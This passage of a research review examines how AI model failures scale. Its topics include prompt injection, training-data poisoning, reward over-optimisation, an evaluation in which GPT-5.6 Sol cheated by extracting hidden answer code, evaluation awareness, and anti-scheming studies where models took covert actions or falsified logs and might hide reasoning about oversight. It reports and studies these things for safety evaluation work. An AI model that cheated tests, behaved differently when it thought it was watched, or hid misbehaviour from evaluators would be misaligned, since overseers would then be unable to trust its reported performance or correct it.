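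In tests of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, bias shrank faster than variance on hard questions as the models grew, so a larger share of the remaining errors was inconsistent. On easy questions, the remaining errors were increasingly the same wrong answer each time. Some of those may be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would make a consistently correct model appear consistently wrong. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

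Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers but does not change the bias. This works for exam questions but often not for agents, because some of their actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and repeated to produce an average.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because all the tasks on which they could measure bias had a clear right answer and a training objective that matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could dominate as the model improves, so their results do not make reward hacking less of a concern. Incoherence is also a share of the errors rather than a count, so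 a model with few failures, nearly all of them erratic, can be safer than one with many consistent failures.

### Errors that users miss

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model declined or failed to answer). They also rated each question by how hard people expect it to be.

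Larger models, and models with further training to follow instructions, were right more often. But they also avoided fewer questions, and many of their extra answers were plausible but wrong. In an invented example, an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model gives twice as many right answers, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones that could mislead users. Each answer it gives is only slightly more likely to be right (63% against 60%), so the danger comes mainly from users who trust it more than that improvement justifies.

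In these tests, models failed more often on questions that people find hard, but they also failed on some easy ones, so people can't protect themselves just by avoiding hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, after adjusting for guessing on the science test. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 Turbo came mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A user who sees a model add two 50-digit numbers will not expect it to fail on 3913 + 92. In a separate experiment, human judges often accepted wrong answers as correct, including on difficult questions.

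Size is only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues also blame developers who train their models never to be evasive. A developer could train for the opposite, so avoidance is a propensity that can change from one release to the next, and a curve fitted to it across model sizes may not hold for later releases.

The newest models in that study date from 2023. Two medical studies offer some evidence on later models, though neither tests the effect of size. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Most were highly accurate when they finished it, but several failed completely on one run after or before a flawless run that, on its own, would have ranked them among the best.

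In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, all the models scored close to the maximum, but models from different families made identical mistakes on the hardest questions. A hospital that checked one model's answers with another would miss those mistakes. Repeating a question reveals whether a model answers inconsistently, but detecting an error that several models share requires someone who knows the right answer.

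### Resistance to attack

Larger models are less affected than smaller ones by some, but not all, kinds of interference. Zhou and colleagues found that size and further training made models less sensitive to the wording of a question, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

Prompt injection occurs when text that a model reads contains instructions from somebody other than its user. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, models improved on a prompt injection task up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse. Small models could not do the task, while large ones were good enough at following instructions that they obeyed the injected ones. McKenzie and colleagues thought this failure was the most likely to keep growing, because models receive instructions and other text in the same form. They also thought that training models with the two clearly marked could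 reduce it.

Poisoned training data is data that an attacker has altered so that a model misbehaves under particular conditions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they learn from more text.

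If that continues, growing datasets will give attackers more opportunities without making the attack harder. A developer who limits contamination to a small percentage of the data would be using the wrong measure. The frontier models of 2026 are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the finding still needs checking at their scale. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the poisoning, because a poisoned model behaves normally until specific conditions arise.

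### Which failures can scaling not fix?

Anwar and colleagues asked how researchers could tell that scaling cannot fix a failure. A flat or falling performance curve is weak evidence, because performance can recover at larger scale, as PaLM's did on Hindsight Neglect. Comparisons of a few commercial models are weaker evidence still. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* argues that larger models still do not understand language as people do, based on how well Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical. ChatGPT-4, the largest, did much better than the other two, but the models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison cannot show where improvement will stop.

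A claim that scaling will not fix a failure is more convincing if it comes with a reason. The network's design may set a limit, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks, which never learned to add longer numbers. In other cases, the training objective rewards the error. Because people write down many false beliefs, a model that gets better at predicting text may repeat them more often, and early tests found larger models less truthful. More of the same training would not obviously correct this, but further training with a different objective might.

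Evaluators can also test whether a better prompt or a little fine-tuning fixes the failure. If it does, the model already had most of the necessary ability, and the failure is not a permanent limit. But whether the fix works may depend on scale. On the Into the Unknown task, a prompt containing an example with written reasoning raised the largest PaLM model's score to 83.4%, while the smallest model fell slightly, from 50.4% to 47.4%. Without that prompt, adding compute would have seemed useless on this task, even though the prompt needed the extra compute to work.

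### Can evaluators foresee a turning point?

Anwar and colleagues also asked how to predict when a worsening trend will reverse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest looking at its cause. A model that falls for an easier task or a misleading example may eventually become capable enough to do the real task. They found it harder to say what would happen where models rely on memorised text or imitate human mistakes. PaLM's results with the original prompts fit this suggestion fairly well:

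| Proposed cause | Tasks | Tasks on which the largest PaLM beat the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading examples | 2 | 2 |
| An easier task | 4 | 1 |
| Reliance on memorised text | 4 | 0 |
| Imitation of human mistakes | 1 | 0 |

This is not an independent test, because McKenzie and colleagues had already seen the PaLM results. GPT-4 still failed on the memorised sayings, but it was almost perfect on the task that they attributed to human mistakes.

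Where an easier task is the cause, a tester could track two abilities separately. Suppose that a question has two options. A model does the real task with probability t. If it does not, it falls for the easier task with probability d and otherwise guesses. Its score is then:

score = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

| Invented model | Falls for the easier task (d) | Does the real task (t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
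| Smallest | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Small | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 19% |
| Large | 95% | 50% | 51% |

The score is still falling at the medium size, although the model has begun to learn the real task. A tester who could measure t could therefore predict the recovery one model size before it appears in the score. Once d is close to 100%, the score can hardly fall further, so nearly any gain in t will raise it.

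A tester could estimate t by writing versions of the questions in which the easier task leads to none of the listed answers. A rounding test, for example, would omit the option that comes from counting decimal places instead of significant figures. Wei and colleagues warn that the two tasks may interact, so measuring them separately would give only an approximate forecast.

Turning points from good to bad are more dangerous than the reverse, because evaluators have little reason to look for a problem while scores improve. On prompt injection, models improved with scale and then got worse, so an evaluator who tested only the smaller models would have predicted steady progress. Testing whether those models were learning to obey instructions wherever they appeared in a text could have given some warning, but only to someone who had already thought of the attack.

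## Do more capable models exploit their objectives and their tests more?

One question in the 2021 call for research on measuring AI risks was whether a slightly more attentive supervisor could steer a much stronger model. The answer matters for testing as well as training, because people or other models grade many tests. If stronger models exploit graders' mistakes more, their scores will rise faster than their real ability. In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences still asks when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and whether this breaks down as the gap in ability grows.

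### How much optimisation a grader can withstand

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

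The researchers optimized answers for the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

The amount of optimisation is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the results:

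best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. Both constants differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b). The table uses invented constants, with a = 1 and two values of b.

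| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward, b = 0.25 | True reward, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With b = 0.25, the result peaks when choosing from about 150 answers, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Reducing b by a fifth, to 0.2, raises the peak by a quarter and moves it to about 1,400 answers.

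Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, and b alone captured the effect of size. The constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so a developer can predict the peak for a proxy before training it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers. When they extended the experiment to 60,000, the true reward followed the curve it predicted.

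The true reward in this experiment came from a 6-billion-parameter model standing in for people, and one example shows that this model makes mistakes too. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 30, it picked a vague sentence about stirring liquids, which had a lower true score. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the 6-billion-parameter model scored above the sponge. The experiment could not measure the harm from exploiting such mistakes.

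### Stronger models and better supervisors

Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. In this experiment, a model five times larger did not need a better proxy. That is encouraging, but neither model could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

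Smaller models may exploit some flaws more than larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features of the preferred answers, such as their length.

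A supervisor can also improve by giving more feedback, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons between answers, and K is the KL divergence allowed. The square root arises because, if the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N randomly drawn answers exceeds the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so a developer can't use them to identify a better answer than the best of those. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The formula also implies that a developer should let K grow in step with log M, since optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's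 errors.

To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. A curve in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. They have not yet tested the law with human judges or by training the language model.

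Collecting fresh feedback during training should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, would add b × d × log k to the final reward. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

### When exploitation starts suddenly

The curves above are smooth, but exploitation can also begin abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They designed nine rewards that each differed from the true goal, and varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, the agents did badly on the true goal. In four of those five cases, performance on the true goal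 dropped sharply at a certain network size because the agents switched strategy.

In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small agents learned to merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. For example, if ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and an eleventh merges, slowing everyone to 27, the average speed is 27. If the eleventh car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 27.3, so the reward is higher even though that car never completes its journey.

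A designer might not have noticed these flaws in advance, because in most cases the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated. But greater ability did not always lead to exploitation. In Riverraid, one reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points in the game.

Pan and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the language model's size hardly mattered. One likely reason is that each of Pan and colleagues' agents had a single task, where one new strategy can change the whole result. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and they note that the true scores on individual questions did not follow a clean trend. An evaluator who tracks only an average rate of exploitation could therefore miss a sudden change on one important task.

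### Cheating on a capability test

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which cheating made the main result unusable. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. The model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends on how METR scores those attempts:

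| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The differences are so large because the cheating affected several of the long tasks that determine where the success rate falls to 50%. In a hypothetical example, a model solves three of ten long tasks without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those four tasks and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would be shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of these tasks, respectively.

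No scoring rule solves the problem of how to count tasks on which a model cheated. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have done them honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks that are hardest for it.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR's usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is a reasonable basis for a decision about one model, but it doesn't help forecasters, because an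 estimate based partly on the trend can't be used to test it. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

It is unclear whether more capable models generally cheat more. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat, so establishing a trend would require results from several models under the same instructions. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) provides one piece of evidence against such a trend. During the part of o3's reinforcement learning that OpenAI examined, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low, even as the model wrote more and more about how its work would be graded.

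### Does awareness of tests grow with size?

A model can also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking a model whether a text comes from a test, counting mentions of testing in its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity with a probe.

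To build a probe, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, one labelled as a test and the other as real use. They average the model's internal activations for each label and subtract the real-use average from the test average, which gives a direction in activation space. They then score new texts by how far their activations lie along that direction. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random test text above a random real-use text. It is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

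*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) applies this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that awareness grows as a power law in model size. But its main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not show the expected rise, citing earlier research that found signs of leaked test data in them. The largest Gemma 3 model was also off the trend. Two of the four remaining families contributed only two sizes each, and one contributed a single model. The analysis also used each model's best-scoring layer, which favors larger models because they have more layers to choose from.

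*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested eleven models from three families on the same 400 texts and did not find a power law. Six of the models were different sizes of Qwen 2.5, from the group that Chaudhary and colleagues had left out. The table shows eight of the eleven models, and its last column shows how often each was right when asked directly whether a text came from a test.

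| Family | Parameters | Probe (AUROC) | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

As model size increases, the probe scores both rise and fall in Qwen 2.5 but only fall in Gemma 2. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test texts and found none. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, though the models may still have had broader exposure to writing about AI testing.

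The two measures often give different results. The small Llama model had the highest probe score of the eleven, but its answers when asked were close to chance, and only 60% of them were usable. A probe shows that a model contains information about testing, but not whether the model uses it. The probe may also be partly detecting a difference in style between the two sets of texts. Chaudhary and colleagues got substantially different probe scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when they changed the template around the prompt. For open models of this size, the evidence does not support a general law.

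### A tenfold rise during training

The clearest increase came from training a single model further. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning compute may be a better variable to plot than model size, but two points are not enough to fit a curve.

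OpenAI later reported that this increase occurred only on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The rate on capability tests stayed at zero. Broader reasoning about grading or monitoring, which OpenAI calls metagaming, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in one test the rate of metagaming went up while the reasoning stayed about the same length. More metagaming did not always bring better behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended about where it began.

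Safety training can raise awareness as well. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn attributes the awareness seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to alignment training. In the joint study, training against scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, had a similar side effect:

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of testing before | Mentions of testing after |
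|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being in a test makes covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. For o3, responses that mentioned testing can explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point improvement, even if every one of them would otherwise have included a covert action. Either the training largely worked, or o3 often recognised tests without mentioning it.

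### When visible misbehaviour declines

The same uncertainty affects any fall in misbehaviour over time. One test gave o3 the chance to falsify a log. At the end of the capability training that OpenAI examined, 54.9% of the model's responses contained metagaming and 95.2% included misaligned actions. In the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

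Counting particular words is also unreliable, because their meaning can change during training. The model used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for many things connected with testing or deception. Rates from tests are also a poor guide to rates in ordinary use. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns, though these figures come from different models.

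METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but it means that a low rate of observed misbehaviour is no longer clear evidence that a model behaves well. METR says that determining whether a model has improved or learned to avoid detection requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

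In July 2026, Apollo Research reported one result that supports the more worrying explanation. Visible misbehaviour was declining in frontier models, but the kind of reinforcement learning used for released models made them more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward.

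## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

A model that behaves the same way in tests as in use can still fail in ways its developer did not see in testing, because a test may cover thousands of queries while a popular model answers billions. The volume of use is therefore a separate dimension of scale.

### What a clean test record allows

If a model fails on a share p of queries, its chance of passing all n independent test queries is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a test with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

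After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 3,000 failures in ten million similar queries. The same test result is also consistent with zero failures. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in ten million queries would require about 30 million trials without a failure.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly perfect benchmark scores can hide large differences in reliability. In ten million queries, a model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 10,000 times, and one that is right 99.999% of the time fails 100 times. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support the first figure and about 300,000 to support the second.

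### Extrapolating from near misses

A model's answers vary, so a query that got a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in a hundred is a near miss even if the test recorded a safe answer. Their method uses near misses to forecast failures:

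1. The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
2. The evaluator converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. For the ten highest scores, the evaluator fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
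4. The evaluator extends the line to rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in a million, and converts the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three kinds of distribution. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution by analogy with scaling laws for loss, because taking the worst of more and more queries is a kind of optimisation. The analogy gives a reason to try the line but does not prove that it will hold.

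Here is an invented example in which an evaluator has tested 1,000 queries. It uses two points to define the line instead of ten.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
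| 1 in 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If the model answers a million such queries once each, the probabilities along the line add up to about 1.3 expected failures. Zero failures on the 1,000 test queries would be consistent with as many as 3,000 failures in that million. The forecast is more than 2,000 times lower only because it assumes that the line continues, so it is no more reliable than that assumption.

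### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

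| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in a larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. In the first row, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average errors were below two percentage points. For safety, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and 34% of the straight-line forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of the bell-curve forecasts.

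In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The average forecasting error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. These errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

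The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, because Jones and colleagues needed real results to check their forecasts against. Forecasting from 10,000 test queries to a billion queries in use would require extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. They expect the method to extend that far but have not shown that it does.

### Measuring very small probabilities

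The first step of the method takes a lot of compute if harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions. With one answer per question, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

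Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. The original model's rate is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers would contain about 100 harmful ones if drawn from the altered model, and probably none if drawn from the original. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

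The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. A reader raised a similar objection to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post that estimates failure rates by mixing two models. If the original model insults people with "buffoon" and the other with "numbskull", mixing them makes only "numbskull" more common. An extrapolation from the mixtures would then miss the original model's use of "buffoon".

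Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem. They fed random inputs to models with one, two or four layers and tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured using 4.3 billion runs, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

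Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried splitting the model's internal activations into two parts and treating them as independent. Recombining the parts from 65,000 runs gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, some of which may produce the rare output even if no real run did. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods like this because there are too many possible inputs to find every catastrophic one by searching.

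A third approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to probabilities in the same range. For example, if each of eight steps has a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, the whole event has a probability of 1 in 100 million. Both this study and Wu and Hilton's concern single tokens, whereas a dangerous answer can take many forms.

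### Forecasts for real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

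They separate the error into random noise, curvature in a line assumed to be straight, and rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million belongs to a particularly dangerous kind. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the scores of other prompts can't be expected to reveal them. This may explain why the forecasts were too low here but more often too high in Jones and colleagues' tests, where a single set of instructions produced all the queries about a substance.

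Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks less likely. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so evaluators should also use measurements that were not used in training.

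### Forecasts checked against deployment

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply and counted the failures. They covered 20 kinds of failure and froze their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it behaved in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

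Over three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of failure that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the forecasts got it right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

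The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search superficially as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

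These are good results for failures common enough to appear in a large sample. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, and a failure at that rate would still occur about 300 times in ten million replies. Extreme-value methods are meant for rarer failures, but Jones and colleagues studied them in simulated deployments, so the two lines of work have not yet been combined.

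Outside evaluators can't use private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 could be used instead to predict failure rates in ChatGPT. About 95% of their predictions were within roughly a factor of ten of the actual rates. This is precise enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to show whether a new model has halved a failure rate.

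### Do the assumptions hold?

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. They argue that this is reasonable for many risks because developers can draw test queries from past use or a small trial release. Williams and colleagues' results support this assumption for ordinary chat, since changes in what users asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused only modest errors. The assumption is riskier for very rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical overall can still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

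The forecasts also assume that attackers do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may, and leave the problem to later work. Angell and colleagues' results suggest how much an attacker could gain by adapting. They had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective wording raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who looks for such wordings is not drawing queries at random from the tested distribution.

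Mistakes in grading matter more as failures become rarer. If a model fails once in a million answers and an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, ten million answers will produce about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. People could check the flagged answers to remove the false alarms, but this would not find the failures that the grader missed.

The assumption furthest from being met is that a failure happens in a single answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents and tools. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that the company has extended its simulations to agents that use tools, but these still depend on how realistically it can imitate the tools. Schmidt Sciences asks for ways to detect failures that are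 delayed or that depend on the path a run takes. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn. Over many turns, however, the product could vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate, and the method would again need a very large sample.

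## How should an evaluation be built to track change with scale?

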